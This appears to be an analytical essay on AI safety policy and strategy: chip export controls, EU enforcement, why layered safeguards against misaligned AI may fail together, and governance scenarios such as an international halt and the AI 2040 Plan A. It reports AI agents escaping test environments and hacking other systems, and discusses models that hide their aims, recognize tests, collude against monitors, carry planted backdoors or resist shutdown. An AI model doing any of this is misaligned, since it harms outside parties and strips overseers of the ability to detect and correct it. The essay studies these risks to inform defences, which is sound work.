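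Recent American policy has focused on limiting China's access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Until then, Chinese developers could use Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them. By early December, Congress was considering stricter controls, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* in The Washington Sun.

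The rule could slow Chinese AI considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A slowdown would help plans that depend on a longer American lead, provided that American companies use the lead to be careful.

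The rule could help or hurt a plan that depends on a treaty. The US could offer to relax it in exchange for Chinese limits, and China would have more reason to call off a race it expects to lose. But China may conclude that the US wants to keep it behind permanently, and put more effort into making its own chips. Kokotajlo thinks China would take talks seriously if the US made a sacrifice, but this rule isn't one, since its main purpose is to restrict Chinese developers.

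The published odds of an ambitious international deal are low. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that its deal is adopted and, if it is adopted, about a 48% chance that it collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply only a 3–10% chance that the deal is adopted and stays in good order for that long. The estimates are the judgments of a small group that recommends the plan. A narrower agreement, such as a promise between countries to report serious accidents to each other, would be easier to reach but would do much less to slow a race.

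The European Union has made more progress with rules that need no treaty with China. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers apply to American companies, and to Chinese ones if they offer their models in Europe. A company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to take precautions whether or not its own government requires them.

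The first serious test of the EU's powers may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU lacks power where a slowdown would need it most, because a company could develop a dangerous model for its own use without putting it on the market.

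### Do the three stand or fall together?

Competition is the clearest common cause of failure. Anthropic cites it as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, and says that governments' concern with competitiveness has held back action on safety. That concern also helps explain the chip controls. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals, but its explanation is consistent with the two delay commitments it kept, which both depend on what competitors do.

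Restraint and coordination also affect each other directly. Binding limits on every company would remove much of Anthropic's reason for not slowing down. Visible restraint by American companies could make it easier for China to believe the US would honour a deal. Treating restraint and coordination as independent would therefore understate the chance of getting both and the chance of getting neither.

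Competition also makes restraint harder to verify. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but it leaves other companies and governments having to trust METR's judgment about how fast Anthropic is moving. A promise to slow down would be hard to verify for the same reason, unless inspectors could see confidential information and others trusted their conclusions.

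A serious incident could strengthen both conditions, and the events of 2026 give this idea some support. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, employees of leading companies asked the government to help pace AI progress, Amodei called for a slowdown, and European regulators began asking questions. So far these responses are mostly words and investigations, and a few months is too short to judge their effect on the companies' pace. Support for restraint can also provoke resistance, as the lawsuit over the supposed slowdown agreement shows. An incident that demonstrated a military use of AI might make governments more eager to race.

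Interpretability's links to the other two are harder to establish. Anthropic says that its uncertainty about its models has weakened the case for action by other companies and governments. But its main example is whether models can help people make biological weapons, and interpretability would settle only part of that question. It could show whether a model had recognized that it was being tested or had held back. Researchers would still need to know whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. Interpretability would matter more for proving that a model had dangerous aims.

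Weak interpretability is a much bigger problem for some agreements than for others. Inspectors can count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use without being able to interpret the models it runs. But without much better tools, nobody could verify well a country's promise that its models have no hidden loyalties or would never help to seize power. Weak interpretability therefore need not prevent a treaty, but it is a reason to prefer one that limits computing power.

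Restraint would probably help interpretability by giving researchers more time to study each model before the next one replaced it. But failures elsewhere can also speed up the work. Anthropic's team now concentrates on tools for immediate use, partly because agents are misbehaving and models' reasoning is becoming less readable. The AI that accelerates capabilities research may also help, and Cammarata wants researchers to use AI agents to test explanations of networks on a large scale. Nobody has shown whether AI helps interpretability as much as it helps capabilities research.

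An estimator should therefore treat restraint and coordination as strongly linked, and try several assumptions about interpretability. The evidence covers about two years and comes largely from one company, so it is too limited to show how strong any of the links are. A costly delay by a leading company would be especially informative, because it would show whether rivals slow down or rush to overtake it. So would a company's decision to withhold a model over an alarming interpretability finding, which would show whether such evidence also persuades competitors and governments.

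## Would different technical safeguards fail together?

Many technical safeguards would probably fail together, though nobody has measured how often. Developers who doubt that any single safeguard is good enough usually rely on defence in depth, stacking several so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This helps less if the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that safeguard doesn't work, and an accident gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Nuclear plants layer their safeguards in this way, combining reliable equipment with monitoring and emergency plans. Google DeepMind's two lines of defence follow the same approach, known as defence in depth, which OpenAI lists among the core principles of its safety work.

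Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case having ten safeguards adds no protection over having one.

### The beta factor

The engineers' beta-factor model covers cases between these extremes. A share of each safeguard's failures, beta (β), comes from a common cause that disables them all, and the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, then approximately:

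P(all fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Suppose q is 0.1 and a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from the common cause. The first term is then 0.01, however many safeguards there are:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

Ten safeguards now fail together about one time in a hundred, a hundred million times as often as they would if they failed independently. Going from three safeguards to ten lowers the risk only from 0.011 to about 0.01, while halving beta would lower the risk with three safeguards to 0.006.

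The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had more than a dozen emergency diesel generators. When an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid in March 2011, the generators started as planned. Within an hour a tsunami flooded most of them, along with batteries and electrical equipment, and three reactors later melted down. Three generators of a different, air-cooled design stayed dry, but two were useless because the water had reached the equipment that connected them. The third generator kept running because everything it depended on had also escaped the flood, and operators used it to help save two other reactors.

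Engineers can estimate beta for pumps and generators from years of operating records. No such records exist for safeguards against a highly capable, misaligned AI, so researchers have to reason about what might defeat each one.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai did this for seven alignment techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
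- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from another AI, which follows principles that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalization has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
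- Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for AIs, trains the AIs to match the combined result, and repeats the process.

They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety, and consider seven:

- Cost: developers are unable or unwilling to accept the technique's costs, such as weaker performance.
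- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AIs that are supposed to check one another work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
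- Generalization: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable. Where their text differs from their own table, the brackets show the answer from the text.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
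| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear (yes) | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (yes) | no (yes) | no | no | yes |

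The three cheap techniques at the top have almost the same weaknesses. RLHF's differ only because it uses no second AI that could collude. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of text, and they need a supervisor who can recognize good work. A developer that used all three would still have no protection from five of the seven failure modes.

An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which Dung and Mai cite, shows that safeguards can fail together. The researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a certain trigger. Training on examples of good behaviour, RLHF, and training on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour did not reliably remove the backdoor, even together. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such a problem would arise by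 accident.

Iterated amplification has two failure modes in Dung and Mai's table but four in their text, where they say that AIs working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude. Dung and Mai later say that early deception may defeat every technique except debate and Scientist AI, so the table is probably wrong about deception. They recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, but by the text's count iterated amplification has twice as many as representation engineering. Their preference for Scientist AI is better supported, since it has at most three.

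### Pairing debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering, if the two are compatible. Debate might expose a deceptive model, because its opponent gains by pointing out its lies. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on a human judge or on two AIs staying rivals. At least one of the two techniques should still work under six of the seven failure modes.

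Generalization is the exception, because it could cause both debate and representation engineering to fail. Debate relies on a model trained to argue honestly being honest elsewhere, and using representation engineering in training might teach a model to hide its deception better. Dung and Mai overlook this when they compare the two techniques, although they say elsewhere in the paper that generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

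Representation engineering and debate are also more likely to fail together if the problems that defeat them tend to occur together. Suppose early deception defeats representation engineering, collusion defeats debate, and each has a 0.2 chance of occurring. If the two are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.04. But models that are hiding their aims from people may be more willing to collude. If the chance of collusion rises to 0.6 when deception occurs, the chance of both is 0.12.

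Cost has to be considered separately, because a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one that nobody uses. In theory, representation engineering and Scientist AI together cover all seven failure modes. But a company that refused to pay for Scientist AI would have only representation engineering, which doesn't protect against deception or bad generalization. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be more able to pay, since they face less commercial pressure.

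### What the yes/no answers leave out

A "yes" in the table may stand for a 1% chance of failure or a 90% chance, so the same table can describe very different odds that two techniques fail together. Suppose they share a failure mode that has a 30% chance of occurring. If each technique then fails 90% of the time, independently of the other, the overall chance that both fail is 24%. If each fails 10% of the time, it is 0.3%.

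Adding up the answers is also risky because the failure modes overlap. A model that behaves well in training and badly after release could count under both deception and generalization. The answers are two people's judgments, and some concern techniques that nobody has used to train a leading model. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory, and they leave out monitoring, testing and other safeguards that work after or around training.

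Their advice on research priorities doesn't depend on the details of the table. They would often favour a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the ones already in use. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing one, leaves a 3% risk, so it is the better addition even though it fails six times as often.

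Dung and Mai would also keep some techniques in reserve. For example, if models trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a method designed to avoid that. Reserve techniques help only if somebody notices the problem in time.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, proposes that developers train a model much as they do now, then audit it with several methods at once, including interpretability and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would release the model once the audits found no more warning signs, and keep monitoring it.

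No single check would be reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that about half a dozen "largely-independent" ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in AI with roughly the ability of a human expert. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from tests. These are different skills, so it is reasonable to expect the checks to be somewhat independent. But several of the checks are tests, and a model that could recognize tests might pass all of those.

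Anthropic proposes to look for such holes directly, by having researchers who know every check build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. This would be better evidence about joint failure than a table of judgments. Getting the model through would reveal a hole, but failing to do so would be only weak reassurance, because a model can be misaligned in many ways the researchers did not try.

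The plan becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers change the training to make a warning go away, they may be selecting for a model that evades the checks. Even without that effect, passing the checks is weaker evidence of alignment after many failures, because the failures suggest that training often produces misaligned models. Suppose the checks catch 90% of dangerously misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If 20% of training attempts produce a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, the chance is about 47%. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, but with only two or three checks, a handful of repeats could be too many.

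The checks could also fail together because the same people interpret their results. Half a dozen independent checks provide much less protection if one company can explain away every warning. Anthropic concedes that many warning signs will be ambiguous and that developers' responses will depend partly on competition. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list that includes a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress after Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, the company blamed a "misconfiguration" and said the incidents were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

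A safeguard may also be missing without anyone knowing. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected Anthropic's defences against chemical and biological weapons, but a check for misalignment could have the same problem. An estimator should therefore count only the safeguards that someone has recently confirmed are working, which may be fewer than the plan lists.

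### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

RLAIF and many monitoring systems rely on one AI to judge another. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of those of the model it judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger one, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Choosing more accurate models for a set of safeguards may therefore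 make the set less diverse.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A judge in RLAIF could reward the same errors, and a monitor could overlook them.

Errors in the official answers could explain some of this agreement, since two good models would both lose marks for the same correct answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some evidence of how often models are wrong at the same time, which agreement on a particular wrong answer doesn't measure. All 37 models in the study were wrong on 160 of roughly 12,000 questions. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. Some questions are hard for every model, which gives their errors a shared cause.

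More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If each of the 15 had been right 80% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

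Majority voting is the wrong way to combine safeguards that miss the same things. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so acting on any single alarm could catch much more than a majority vote. It would also raise more false alarms. If 15 independent monitors each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, people would have to investigate 14% of those tasks.

Answering exam questions is very different from catching an AI that is trying to hide something, so these studies can't give a value of beta for AI monitors. They do make a value near zero hard to believe. They also leave out deliberate collusion, which could make joint failures even more common.

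### Safe because the model is not capable enough

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic applies layered reasoning to its own models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. For pervasive misalignment that it has missed, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. By its own estimates, the safeguards are therefore weaker when its audits have failed.

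Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

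The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. Their verdict supports Anthropic's estimate of the risk much more than it supports the safeguards.

Limited capability keeps risk low while it lasts, but developers are working to make models more capable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that, if it could, it would try and every safeguard would fail. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to 5%, even though the safeguards are no worse.

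These checks would probably get worse too. A more capable model may be better at recognizing tests, keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning and evading monitors, so growing capability is a common cause of failure for all of them. If greater capability raised the 10% in the example to 30%, the risk would be 15%. Anthropic's report lists several of these worries among its limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

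AI capabilities have advanced since July. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results people can verify, though it thought the new model probably could not fully automate AI research. The same general improvements that help with these tasks could also help with covert sabotage, although that is a different skill.

It is also getting harder to tell how much longer limited capability will keep the risk low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Those tests can no longer show how much more capable the next model is, so Anthropic's main reason for expecting low risk could stop being true before its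 measurements show the change.

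## What has to go right in each of the main strategies?

Every main strategy for advanced AI needs several things to go right, so counting the requirements is little help in comparing them. The strategies differ more in how much damage a failure would do and whether people could then switch to another strategy.

Barnett and Scher compare four strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and they think that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control and kill everyone. Their four scenarios are:

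- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build superintelligence first, then uses it to control AI development in the rest of the world.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies go on making most of the decisions, much as they do now.
- **Threat of Sabotage.** Rival powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

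Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four risks. One is "bad lock-in", which means that the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | Where it could lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Cautious development once the science is ready |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | A halt, if the government sees that the project is too dangerous |
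| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | A national project, threats of sabotage or an off switch |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | An off switch, if the rivals agree to formal monitoring |

The ratings are judgments and depend heavily on the belief that alignment is very hard. Someone who thought alignment was easy would lower both "high" ratings for loss of control, but would have no reason to change the ratings for war.

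### Off Switch and Halt

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a halt in detail. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic). This limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took about four and five times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

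For such a halt to succeed:

- The United States and China must both agree. The treaty's authors admit that the political will does not yet exist.
- Other countries must join, or the coalition must be able to stop them. The authors estimate that a pause by the US alone might buy six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both powers might buy a couple of years before somebody else did.
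- Inspectors must find the existing chips, track new ones and check what they are running.
- Bans on research must hold. Better algorithms would let people train more dangerous models without crossing the limit, so the treaty also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence. Ideas are harder to count than chips, and enforcement would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.
- The halt must last until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.
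- Researchers must use that time to find out how.

Barnett and Scher concede that a halt is hard to achieve and is "not a complete strategy", because it leaves open what happens afterwards. They suggest that a single international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, might then develop AI cautiously.

MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, recommends building the off switch first if a halt is not yet politically possible. This step needs less agreement than a halt, because people who disagree about the danger can still want the ability to stop. Somebody must still decide to use the switch in time. A frightening accident might prompt that decision, but MIRI warns that one may not happen before the catastrophe.

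### US National Project

Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but say Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both described versions of one. Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. A country that got far enough ahead could stop everyone else's dangerous projects without negotiating a treaty. Some supporters also fear what a rival would do with the same lead. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), does not argue for a national project, but thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably produce a single global dictator.

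Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for the project:

- keep a lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- develop the AI despite possible limits on hardware or software
- avoid building misaligned AI that people cannot control
- turn the lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else
- avoid failures of government, such as an authoritarian seizure of power

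If the project has a 0.8 chance of meeting each challenge, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8 to the seventh power, or 0.21. But two of the seven failures might be harmless. If the hardware were inadequate, there would be no superintelligence to lose control of, and if the US could not turn its lead into dominance, it might still have safe AI. The chance of meeting the other five is 0.33.

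The challenges are also linked. Good security protects the American lead and keeps AI away from terrorists, so those two conditions will tend to hold together. Meeting other conditions can make some harder to meet. A large American lead gives China more reason to attack before it is too late, and an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries could also help a president dominate the US.

The US lead is less secure than its size suggests. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the US in May 2025. But limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are hindering American construction, while China is mobilizing to catch up.

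Misalignment is the most serious of the seven challenges because winning the race would not help with it. MIRI argues that even if the US beat every rival, the AI systems would eventually hold the power. This argument depends on MIRI's view that nobody will know how to align them in time. Even someone less pessimistic should expect alignment to be less likely to be solved under the project than during a halt, since the project might have months for the work instead of decades.

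### Light-Touch

Light-Touch's main advantage is that it needs no new agreement. For it to end well, companies must keep increasingly powerful systems under control while competing with one another, and must stop foreign spies from stealing the most dangerous models. Defences must also keep up with people who misuse openly released models, and rival governments must not go to war over the results.

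In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to Plan A, Maxwell Tabarrok argues for relying on the market. He asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model from 2026, any safer. He argues that alignment has improved alongside capabilities and will probably continue to, because customers want products they can control. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice, but it is weaker for a model that hides its aims, or for harm to outsiders, such as the hack of Hugging Face.

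Ramez Naam, another critic in the collection, supports third-party audits but thinks tight controls on computing would likely lead to authoritarianism. He doubts that AI could improve itself explosively, because each gain takes much more computing power than the last. He says evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control would help change his mind. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is some evidence of acceleration, but a single doubling of the rate is far short of explosive improvement.

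Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours building defences such as secure hardware and pandemic protection as fast as possible, a strategy he calls defensive acceleration. He thinks this is worth doing whether or not superintelligence is near. Barnett and Scher doubt it would be enough, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

They also know of no credible account of how Light-Touch could last. They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. Light-Touch is therefore more a starting point than a strategy, and its outcome depends on which of the other three strategies replaces it.

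### Threat of Sabotage

This scenario requires little trust. Barnett and Scher compare it to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another from dangerous AI projects. Each state must be able to see what its rivals are building and sabotage it before a rival gains a decisive advantage. The sabotage must not escalate into war.

Security also has to fall within a narrow range. It must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to get in. A national project requires good security, so a government that prepares for such a project makes this scenario less stable. Visibility could also disappear if training no longer needed many thousands of advanced chips in one place.

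MIRI points out that even in a stable standoff, countries could stop racing for military advantage but still build advanced AI for economic reasons, and some of those systems might escape control. A standoff could become safer if the rivals gave one another formal access for monitoring, as the US and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear treaties, which would make it much like an off switch.

### Does a halt have the fewest conditions?

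Dickens thinks Off Switch and Halt needs the fewest things to go right, but it has six conditions in the list above, only one fewer than the national project. The lists are also hard to compare, because "the halt must last" is a long series of conditions, one for every year.

If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving 25 years is 0.98 to the 25th power, or 0.60. The 2% is invented and, judging by past agreements, may be optimistic. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a treaty lasts 30 years on average and its risk of collapse is the same every year, its chance of surviving 25 years is only 0.43.

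If the other five conditions each have a 0.8 chance, and all are independent, the halt's overall chance of success is 0.8^5 × 0.60, or about 0.20, almost the same as the national project's 0.21.

The better argument for a halt is that most of its failures leave people able to try something else. If the US and China never agree, the world is about where it started. If the treaty collapses after 15 years, the race resumes, but researchers have had 15 more years to study alignment. If a national project builds misaligned superintelligence, people probably won't get a second attempt. This advantage of a halt depends on detecting violations, because a secret project that built superintelligence during the halt could also leave people unable to try again.

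The order in which countries try the strategies also matters. MIRI thinks a halt is more likely to lead to authoritarian lock-in if it follows a national project, because one country could then dictate the terms.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines an off switch with continued development. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president has five options, which Kokotajlo described in August 2026 to Lawfare, a legal and national security site:

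- Plan D: race at full speed.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months, but stay ahead of China.
- Plan B: slow down, and hold China back with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan A: make a deal with China to develop AI slowly and openly.
- Plan S: make a deal to shut development down.

The president chooses Plan A, which rests on four principles. The first is to buy time by banning an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. The second is total research transparency, which requires companies to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, but keeps customers' conversations private. The third is to spread advanced AI among many companies and countries so that nobody gains a monopoly. The fourth is to keep progress reversible by making sure countries can destroy the new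 data centres if the deal breaks down.

In the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. They pause in the middle of the decade, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Because the systems may not be trustworthy, AIs from other companies monitor them. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If nobody has solved alignment, the pause can continue. In the scenario, it is solved by about 2040, and superintelligence follows.

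The deal could fail in negotiation, and the alignment work could fail afterwards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, so the plan depends on getting honest help from AIs that people cannot yet fully trust. According to *Executive summary* (2026), by the blogger hardlyworking1, the authors worry most about a harmful AI design getting past all the safeguards.

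### What Plan A needs to verify

Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how they could. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the two governments could track all new ones. Most existing chips sit in data centres that are too big to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Monitoring equipment for the data centres would take another year or two to develop.

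Data centres that serve customers would have slow links between their chips, which would make training a new model there extremely inefficient. Training would happen in separate centres, where inspectors from several countries would make sure that everything was logged and published. 80,000 Hours reports an initial hardware cost of a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

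The remaining 1.5% of chips puts a time limit on the plan. The authors assume that China hides as many chips as it can and uses them to build dangerous AI. They calculate that such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That leaves enough time for Plan A, but perhaps not for a halt of several decades.

### Does it leave algorithms too free?

The calculation about hidden chips assumes that powerful AI will still need many chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this assumption was the main weakness of Plan A. Researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and under the plan they would have to publish it. The reader wanted legal penalties for spreading such knowledge, and wanted China and the United States to station officials in each other's laboratories.

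Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of computing power anyway. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's post, another reader added that there have been few sudden breakthroughs that used far less computing power than leading models. These are reasons to think the danger is small in any one year, but they are less reassuring over a decade in which millions of expert-level AIs are doing research.

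If the two governments kept an extremely efficient algorithm to themselves, either could run it in secret, and each would suspect the other of doing so. Kokotajlo worries that limits on what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if they have political support.

The reader's worry also applies to MIRI's treaty, but the treaty at least bans the research. Under Plan A, companies can investigate a dangerous technique, publish it and then leave it unused. Davidson points out that a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned techniques almost at once.

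### What happens if the deal collapses?

The chips that pile up under Plan A would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal broke down and nobody destroyed them. Forethought's Davidson, who calls them "dry tinder", calculates that the world's computing power would reach about 100 times its level at the start of the pause by 2033, and about 10,000 times that level by 2040.

He says the authors estimate that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rough figure of three. For an explosion that would originally have taken a year:

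| When the deal collapses | Computing power | Duration if each tenfold increase triples the speed | Duration if it makes it five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 41 days | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

The reversibility rule is supposed to prevent this. Each country builds its new data centres within its rival's reach and makes its new chips depend on regular encrypted messages from the rival. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal broke down, the owners would destroy their own chips rather than let the rival take them. The race would then restart with roughly the computing power that existed before the deal.

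Davidson doubts that governments would enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage enforcement. If the US cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. Destroying the data centres would also leave China further behind, with about a tenth of the US's computing power instead of about half. And because the new chip factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, enforcement could wipe out most of both economies.

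*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, raises the opposite danger, that a government might use its power to destroy for some other reason. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that China could cripple both countries' computing if its own economy depended less on computing. Governments might have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to tell them that a dangerous AI project had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch.

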